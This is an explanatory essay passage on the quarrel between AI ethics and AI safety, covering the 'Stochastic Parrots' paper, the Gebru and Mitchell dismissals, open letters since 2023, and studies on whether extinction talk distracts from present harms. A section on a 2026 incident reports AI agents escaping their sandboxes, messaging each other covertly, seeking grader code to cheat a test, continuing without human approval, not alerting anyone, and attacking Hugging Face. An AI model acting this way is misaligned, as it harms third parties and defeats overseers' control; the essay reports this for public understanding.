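People supply the missing meaning themselves because they habitually assume that someone who writes fluently means something by it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent enough that they took it as what he meant. Bender and Gebru also warned that extremists could use language models to fill message boards with imaginary supporters. In both cases, no one is answerable for whether the text is true.

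They thought the same illusion was misleading researchers. Models did well on tests of "language understanding", but closer study had found that some relied on accidental clues in the questions. If researchers were being misled, their work on bigger models was taking effort away from other approaches.

One testable part of the argument is Bender and colleagues' claim that a model's text is not based on "any model of the world". Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the model, and when they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model's next moves changed to match. This is strong evidence that training on form alone can produce an internal representation of what the form describes, at least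 in a simple game.

A model can also perform very well on familiar tasks and still have a poor picture of what it is describing. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map they reconstructed from its answers had impossible roads, and its directions became much less reliable when they forced it to take detours.

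By 2026 language models were also proving new mathematical results and writing a great deal of working software, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that they stitch words together "haphazardly". A defender of the paper can reply that mathematics and programming are unusual, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program without any reference to what either is about, so manipulating symbols ought to work best there. Developers also now reward models for answers that pass such checks, as well as training them to predict text, so the newest systems go beyond the paper's definition of a language model. These are fair points, but the claim about understanding still has much less practical force than it had in 2021, because people can find out whether a model can do a mathematician's work without settling whether it understands the proof.

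The results do not show that a model means what it says or intends to tell the reader anything, and they do not make anyone responsible for its mistakes. The argument about accountability therefore holds even if the parrot comparison is wrong, and it may matter more when people have good reason to trust a model on most questions.

### The order to withdraw the paper

Gebru told Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, about the draft that autumn, well before the company's managers objected to it. He replied that he would learn from reading it. On 19 November Megan Kacholia, one of his vice-presidents, called a video meeting at short notice and told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it by 27 November. According to Gebru, Kacholia said that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

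On Thanksgiving Day Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio (Yoshua's brother), read her a list of objections from a document he was not allowed to send her. According to the document, the paper was too gloomy, and Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking what she could change. In December, she told MIT Technology Review that Kacholia's only response was to ask her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

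On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to prepare her team. The other went to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. In it, Gebru accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for acting on them.

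Kacholia rejected Gebru's conditions the next day and ended her employment immediately, partly because of the email to the list, which Kacholia considered unfit for a Google manager. Google says Gebru resigned, but Gebru says Google fired her. She had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, but on a later date that they would agree on. Since Google made her leave immediately instead, "fired" is the more accurate word.

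Dean gave staff two reasons for rejecting the paper: that the authors had shared it a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and warned the public relations and policy staff two months earlier. Both accounts of the timing could be true, since she could have shown colleagues a draft before submitting it for formal approval. But MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had only ever checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the references. The draft cited 128 works, including several on smaller models.

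Dean was right that the energy figures needed correcting, but Patterson's correction, which Dean co-wrote, came out four months after Gebru left. In any case, authors normally deal with a missing reference by adding it. Reviewers for the FAccT conference accepted the paper.

It is still unclear who decided to stop the paper, and why. One Google employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, the company's main sources of money. BERT was already part of the search engine. Some people blamed rivalry with other "responsible AI" teams. Gebru had also spent two years confronting managers about racism and sexism, and she doubted that the paper was the whole explanation.

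By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship".

### Mitchell's dismissal and the conference

Mitchell believed that discrimination had contributed to Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources, she wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept about discriminatory incidents. Google's security system detected this, and in January the company locked her out of its network, as Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) reported. Google fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

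Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equality. Both explanations could be true, because she may have broken the rules to collect evidence of discrimination. The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reported that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action. But Google did not publish their findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

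Dean apologised for how Google had handled Gebru's departure, though not for the decision itself. NDTV reported that the company would start grading executives on diversity goals. Google also put the Ethical AI team under a new head, Marian Croak. It told researchers that papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams, which made it easier for the company to stop another paper like "Stochastic Parrots".

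Gebru had helped to found FAccT, and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs. The conference's organisers decided on 26 February to drop Google as a sponsor, according to Collective Action in Tech (2021), which records protests by technology workers. In Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*, Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, described the decision as a "pause" while they reconsidered their sponsorship policy. The paper appeared at the conference in March under four names: Bender, Gebru, Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", who gave her affiliation as "The Aether".

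### What people in AI safety said

Few people concerned with AI safety seem to have commented publicly. One Google employee did, in *Google’s Ethical AI team and AI Safety*, written on the day of Mitchell's dismissal and posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. The employee thought little of the paper's subject, ranking energy use low among ethical priorities because people could weigh it against the benefits of AI or offset it by capturing carbon. The employee nevertheless called the firings a serious blow to AI safety.

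The employee reasoned that if somebody worked out how to align a very powerful AI system, the safe version would probably take longer to build than the unsafe one, so some manager would object. A large company would therefore need a team that understood the solution and had enough influence to insist on it. The employee had hoped that ethics teams would do this job, and guessed that an ethics team that had a solution and was in a position to use it would be at least 80% likely to push it through, compared with about 30% for any other team. But Google had just got rid of two people for trying to influence what the company did. If it would not tolerate criticism of its language models' energy use, it was unlikely to accept a long delay to its most valuable product.

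The percentages were guesses, but the argument does not depend on them. A commenter who worked at Microsoft raised a better objection, that ethics teams worry about AI making mistakes, while people on LessWrong worry about AI pursuing the wrong goal too well. An ethics team might therefore have no interest in promoting an alignment plan. The employee replied that the mistakes were alignment problems, and that failing to see this was perhaps the biggest problem in both fields.

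Others preferred to stay out of it. One commenter called the events too messy and said they had already learned all they needed to know about AI governance from the paper. The employee concluded that people were keeping quiet because anything they said might sound political. One post and its comments don't represent a whole field, but they show that in 2021 at least one person in AI safety saw the danger to their own side.

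### Ethics and safety teams at other companies

Similar things happened at other companies, first to ethics teams. In 2021, Twitter's machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, published evidence that the company's photo-cropping program favoured white people and women, and Twitter largely stopped using it. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and within days cut almost the entire team, along with about half of all staff. In March 2023, news reports revealed that Microsoft had laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 people. Microsoft kept a separate office that wrote its rules on responsible AI, but the team it closed had helped designers apply such rules to products. It closed the team while it was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into those products.

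People working on alignment later faced the same pressures. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Safety researchers were still resigning from AI companies over such concerns in 2026.

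The cases differ in that Google forced out two critics, Musk was cutting staff everywhere, and Leike left by choice. The companies also did not give up the work entirely. Google, for example, said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI. But a company can always close a team it pays for, whether the team studies racist language or superintelligence, and it has the most reason to when the team's advice would delay a product.

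Gebru concluded that more of the research had to happen outside the companies, and in December 2021 she founded an independent institute, DAIR, with money from charitable foundations. She did not want ethics researchers to leave industry altogether, but said those who stayed would need legal protection as whistleblowers. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worried about risks as serious as human extinction, published an open letter asking for similar protection.

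## What have the two sides quarrelled about in public since 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the general public was arguing about AI. The two communities now had a large audience, and they used it partly to criticise each other. Bristow and colleagues trace wider awareness of the tension to an exchange over an open letter in March 2023.

### The pause letter

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. The letter asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, and one day outnumber and replace us.

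The open letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. But Bender and Gebru had argued that language models only seem to understand what they write. On 31 March they and their two listed co-authors, including Mitchell under her real name, replied that the harm comes from what people and companies do with AI and is happening now: companies exploit workers, take other people's data, fill the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrate power in a few hands. They accused the signatories of directing attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds", a preoccupation they blamed on longtermism.

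Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone meant only claiming that they supported that sentence. This was a weak defence, because the cited authors rejected the sentence's phrase about human-competitive intelligence.

The two groups agreed more about remedies than their tone suggests. The letter also called for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and liability for harm that AI causes, and the reply endorsed the watermarks. The reply's authors therefore went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the present harms. The two groups disagreed mainly about the source of the danger. The signatories thought it grew as systems became more capable, so they wanted to stop training stronger ones for six months. The reply's authors thought it came from how companies behaved, and companies could keep exploiting workers during the pause.

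Some people in AI safety thought the letter was too mild. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that he had not signed it because it understated the danger, and he called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. No laboratory paused, and Musk was setting up his own AI company at the time.

### Hinton, the extinction statement and the "ghost story"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning possible, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. When CNN asked him about Gebru, he said the concerns of Google's earlier critics "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

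Hinton was ranking the dangers by how bad they could get. Whittaker, by then president of the messaging service Signal, objected, as Crawford had in 2016, to whose danger was being counted. In remarks reproduced in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that such arguments imply waiting until the most privileged people are threatened before calling a risk big enough to care about. Hinton could correctly answer that an AI takeover would threaten low-paid workers too, but that would not explain why the harm already done to them had attracted so much less attention.

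On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Whittaker pointed out to The Guardian that some of the people giving the warning could pause AI themselves if they wanted to. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, answered the charge of neglecting present harms by saying that bias and misinformation were also important and urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

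Whittaker also rejected the claim about extinction. She told MIT Technology Review in June that there was no more evidence for it than there was in 1950, and that "ghost stories are contagious" because being afraid is exciting. In an editorial later that month, Nature's editors told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. The objection to that dominance would be just as strong if the executives were right about extinction, because the public would then have even more reason to want a say.

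### The letter before Bletchley

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and companies to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, wrote to him, calling the summit a closed event preoccupied with remote existential risks. They said it left out the people most affected by AI, such as workers fired by an algorithm or loan applicants rejected by one because of their postcode. They also objected that the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules.

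The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, took up part of this complaint in a speech in London on the summit's first day. If an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not existential for him? She changed the meaning of "existential" from a threat to humanity to a threat to one person's life in order to argue that governments should deal with both.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

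In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. The second condition would let the public block even a safe system, which is closer to what Whittaker and the Bletchley protesters wanted than anything in the extinction statement.

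The unusual mix of signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's xAI did not sign. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had been willing in 2023 to call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but this statement called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. Tegmark said he felt for them because they were stuck in a race that none could stop alone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague demand into policy.

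### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to investigate. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), the investigations found that over several months more than 1,000 agents had used at least one unknown software flaw to escape the environments meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. They then found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and passed information to later agents. One agent led the attack on Hugging Face and about 700 followed.

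The agents had already found a way to cheat on their test, and most of those involved were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them. Some wrote that people had not approved of what they were doing, but continued. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. Other agents compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company has said little about it.

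Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation for METR, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that OpenAI's rogue agent was a "canary in the coal mine". But OpenAI had given the outside investigators limited data, and they called their own review brief. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI for its analysis. The investigators' account of what the agents did is therefore more reliable than their account of why.

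In the same month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They worried that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing this down, since no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Laura Weidinger of Google, who had earlier led a study of the ethical and social harms of language models, also signed. In her comment she warned of a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest.

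On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent most of his career at OpenAI, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reported 153 million views in 36 hours. Two former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and said nobody yet had a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks said senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones.

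Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

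- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Other people replied on several different questions, and someone could agree with Amodei on some but not others.

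### Is the danger real?

Gebru said in October that claims of an existential threat were overblown. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her complaint that executives market their products as "all-knowing" and "superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Asianet Newsable reported that Andrew Ng, who had made the comparison with overpopulation on Mars, called the fear of extinction "much more science fiction than science" on Bloomberg TV. He accepted that cybersecurity was a real risk but wanted people to treat it as a practical engineering problem.

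The Hugging Face agents fit Gebru's description because they were unreliable, doing what nobody had asked for. They also count against her conclusion, because they were capable enough to break into another company, and a faulty system can be more dangerous if it is powerful.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted that AI does harm and carries many real risks, but told readers not to worry about human extinction by 2030. He valued Coxon's account of what people inside the companies think, but said that Coxon made some other claims outside his expertise. Hubinger's and Marks's posts are likewise good evidence that Anthropic's staff are frightened, but much weaker evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

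Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objected to this sort of deference, saying that journalists believed industry insiders but ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". People who build language models know more than most about what the models can do. But whether an AI system could take over also depends on how armies, banks and electricity networks would respond, and building a model does not make anyone an expert on that.

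### Do the companies mean what they say?

Gebru called the industry's warnings a route to "regulatory capture", in which companies get the rules that suit them. Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also suspected a commercial motive. The investor Steve Eisman said that AI companies had nothing to protect them from competitors and were trying to "manufacture a crisis" that would lead to regulation. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, also uses the phrase "regulatory capture" about Anthropic, according to a September broadcast on TPT, a public television station in Minnesota. But Sacks has campaigned against strict regulation, while Gebru wants stricter laws for AI companies.

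If warnings of extinction were simply good for business, more of the industry should be giving them, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips, both opposed a general slowdown. Amodei also wrote about AI accidents in *Concrete Problems* in 2016, years before he had a company to promote.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a better criticism because it did not require Amodei to be lying. Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". His proposals all benefited Anthropic, and Karpf expected him to revise any that hindered the company. Coxon's account of developers who fear the technology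 but fear falling behind even more also suggests that a sincere executive may be unable to stop.

### Who should make the rules?

Karpf mainly objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the law requires them, and that banks face heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as its engineers earned, he argued, they would not be independent, and if they earned a fifth of that, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. He thought the likely result was another Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

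In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan argued that AI companies are already subject to the law, pointing out that people can sue over defective products and negligence. Khan is a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law. She wanted prosecutors to hold executives responsible for the Hugging Face attack now, and she also wanted Congress to require testing and independent supervision. Gebru likewise accused the companies of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

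Amodei wanted more than self-regulation. He asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators too, and in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed pursuing voluntary standards in parallel with legislation, which takes time. In November, he outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This answers Karpf's point about legal force, although a company that helps write the law can still shape it to its advantage.

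Distrust of the companies was just as strong within AI safety. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a firm that tests advanced models, told NPR that everyone was relying on developers to investigate incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers were doing neither. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". Critics of bias and of superintelligence could therefore both want inspectors whom the company cannot dismiss.

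The two sides might want regulators to look for different things. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) proposed a new federal agency that would enforce safety testing, protect personal data and promote competition. They warned that rules for a few frontier companies would not address older problems with surveillance and monopoly. Hassabis had suggested an industry body with a narrower task, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

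### What should people do first?

Amodei wanted to spend the extra time on alignment research. His examples of serious risks included loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not discrimination. Gebru thought this kind of emphasis was a mistake. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she told CNN that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between countries draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and concentrated power. Ng had a different objection, calling talk of extinction a distraction from practical safety engineering.

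Hendrycks answered in 2023 that societies can handle several risks at once. That is true, but space on a newspaper page and money in a research grant are limited. Whether one side has gained attention or funding that the other lost is a question of fact that slogans and open letters can't settle.

### Whose position moved?

Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the new models made the extra time useful. He still rejected the pause letter's proposal, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Altman, who had criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, also now accepted the case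 for pacing development.

Hinton and MIRI had no need to change their positions, since they had been warning of a takeover all along. Ng's view of extinction is much the same as in 2015. Gebru has kept to the position she took in reply to the pause letter. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a November podcast with the journalist Gil Duran (2026), she said that the industry's data centres were not really necessary. Evidence that AI has become more capable was never likely to persuade her, because much of her objection concerns who controls it and who pays for it.

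Some of the critics' potential allies on the American left have moved closer to AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel with Tegmark on the existential threat of AI. Bender and Hanna (2026) treated this as a descent into "doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. In September the left-leaning news site Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who argued that the threat was real, and the next day it published Marx's sceptical essay.

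## Have the two sides competed for attention and money?

In public quarrels since 2023, critics of AI safety have repeatedly called talk of extinction a distraction. More precisely, the claim is that present harms get less attention, money or staff than they would if people talked less about future catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention, preparedness and funding. Most people who took a side in 2023 on whether one field had gained at the other's expense offered no evidence.

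Talk of AI killing everyone may or may not crowd out other subjects, regardless of whether the danger is real. The size of the danger matters for judging whether crowding out would be bad.

### A fixed pool or a growing one

Häggström describes two possibilities. If the total attention and money available for the dangers of AI is fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But warnings about extinction might also make people take the whole subject more seriously. The total would then grow, and AI ethics could receive some of the increase.

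Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 80 about present harms and 20 about future catastrophe. Then a famous scientist resigns to warn the public, and the number about catastrophe rises to 50. If the paper still has room for only 100 articles, 50 will be about present harms. If the editors become more interested in AI generally and run 160, 110 will be about present harms. Coverage of present harms shrinks only if the total grows by less than 30.

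If the total reaches 160, present harms get more articles than before but a smaller share, 69% instead of 80%. An ethics researcher could complain about the smaller share while a safety researcher pointed to the higher number, and both would be right. Even the higher number doesn't show whether present harms lost coverage, because the paper might have run 130 articles on them if the scientist had kept quiet.

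In Noema magazine in 2023, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. This is a reason to expect the two sides to compete for a fixed pool of attention. But Richards and his colleagues were mainly worried that talk of human extinction from AI would distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If they were right, articles about AI catastrophe might replace articles about the climate without reducing the number about biased software.

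Häggström had expected to find each side accusing the other of using up all the oxygen. Instead he found that the demands to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. People in AI safety almost never complained to him about the ethicists' actual work, only about being told to be quiet. (They were talking to someone sympathetic, so he may have heard the politer half of it.)

### Experiments on public opinion

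*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of the claim. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style the same across groups.

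The participants then rated the dangers. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen. These were the changes compared with the control group:

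| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few will look true by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted P of 0.051. It did not reappear in the larger third study. However, all participants in the third study were American, while half of those in the second were British, so an effect on British readers remains possible.

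This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of longer exposure or of direct competition for attention. The participants read the headlines once and answered immediately. They also gave ratings, which let them call every danger serious, whereas an editor with one free page has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings as well, but their test of the distraction claim rests on the ratings. Hoes made a more careful claim than the paper's title does when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

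A much smaller experiment by Friedrich, in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, tested the effect in both directions. For a four-week project in a 2023 course on AI governance, he asked some of the 82 participants about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. In his summary, *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, he reports that neither order lowered concern about the other subject or support for funding research on it. People who began with safety were somewhat more willing to support policies against bias, while starting with bias had no significant effect on support for safety.

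Participants who were more concerned about one subject also tended to be more concerned about the other, with a correlation of 0.28 (where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). The sample was 82 students, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47, and the result may not hold for other groups. The experiment slightly supports the growing-pool model but can't establish it alone.

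These results changed few minds in public. Arvind Narayanan did say that he had been wrong about distraction, but in remarks reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, he explained that he had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. He distinguished distraction in individuals' opinions, which they had studied, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments. He thought neither had happened, and that since 2023 the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other while refusing to work together.

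The LessWrong post reverses the accusation, claiming that "ethics" concerns have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the American administration and in Congress that it is hard to get officials to listen to warnings about extinction, though they are willing to discuss the danger once someone has the chance to explain it. The post offers no measurements, so for now its claim lacks supporting data, as the original distraction claim did in 2023.

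### What happened after spring 2023

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself nearer to the safety side, looked for evidence outside experiments that attention to AI safety distracts from AI ethics. He reasoned that if the two were rivals, AI ethics should have suffered after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement brought a burst of attention to AI safety within about ten weeks.

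Some of his evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. He tried to estimate how interest in extinction from AI, as distinct from interest in AI generally, affected searches for 14 people, organisations and subjects connected with more immediate harms. For ten of them he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to increase searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. It seemed to reduce searches for "copyright", a word with many uses unrelated to AI, and, very slightly, searches for "AI ethics". Searches for "AI ethics" still rose overall, but on this estimate they would have risen a bit more without the interest in extinction.

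Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan also gained Twitter followers faster during or soon after the burst. But all three were publicly criticising the talk of extinction at the time, so someone may have followed Bender for her attacks on the pause letter without becoming interested in issues such as bail decisions.

Grunewald called each piece of his evidence weak by itself, and ChatGPT makes the evidence harder to interpret because it was making people curious about everything to do with AI. Häggström still reads the figures as pointing "quite clearly" to a substantial net gain for AI ethics in 2023, though he adds that they cannot show what caused it. The figures are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that AI ethics was being deprived of attention that year.

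### Legislators and editors

Public concern is only a loose guide to what parliaments and newsrooms do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how institutions set their agendas, whose expertise they use and what regulators attend to. It contrasts that result with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms harder to see.

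The limited evidence on American state legislators suggests that concern about catastrophe has displaced little else. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared state committee reports on AI with research papers on how people interact with computers. AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values was discussed in 48% of the papers but none of the committee reports. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. If state legislators have a fixed amount of attention to give, AI safety is the field that has missed out. But counting how often a subject comes up is a rough measure of attention, and national governments may differ from state committees. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects closely related to human extinction, which even Grunewald counted as some evidence of crowding out.

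Newspapers also seem to prefer present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage leans towards tangible effects on society, such as economic and environmental damage, misuse and misinformation. Misinformation figured more prominently in the news than in academic papers on AI risk. This fits the results of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They found that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Such warnings may therefore draw less attention away from present harms than critics fear.

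Some policies also help one cause at the other's expense, as a commenter on Friedrich's summary pointed out. Many safety analysts have wanted few companies at the frontier, because fewer competitors should mean less of a race, but that concentrates power, one of the main things AI ethics objects to. A reply suggested that other laws, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act, could limit the companies' power. That might work, but a government would have to pass both laws. A survey in which people approve of everything would not reveal this conflict.

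### The distraction claim as an argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to turn the critics' remarks into an argument with explicit premises. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on policy while they call for self-regulation.
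- It leads companies to frame the debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of AI safety has to reject one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

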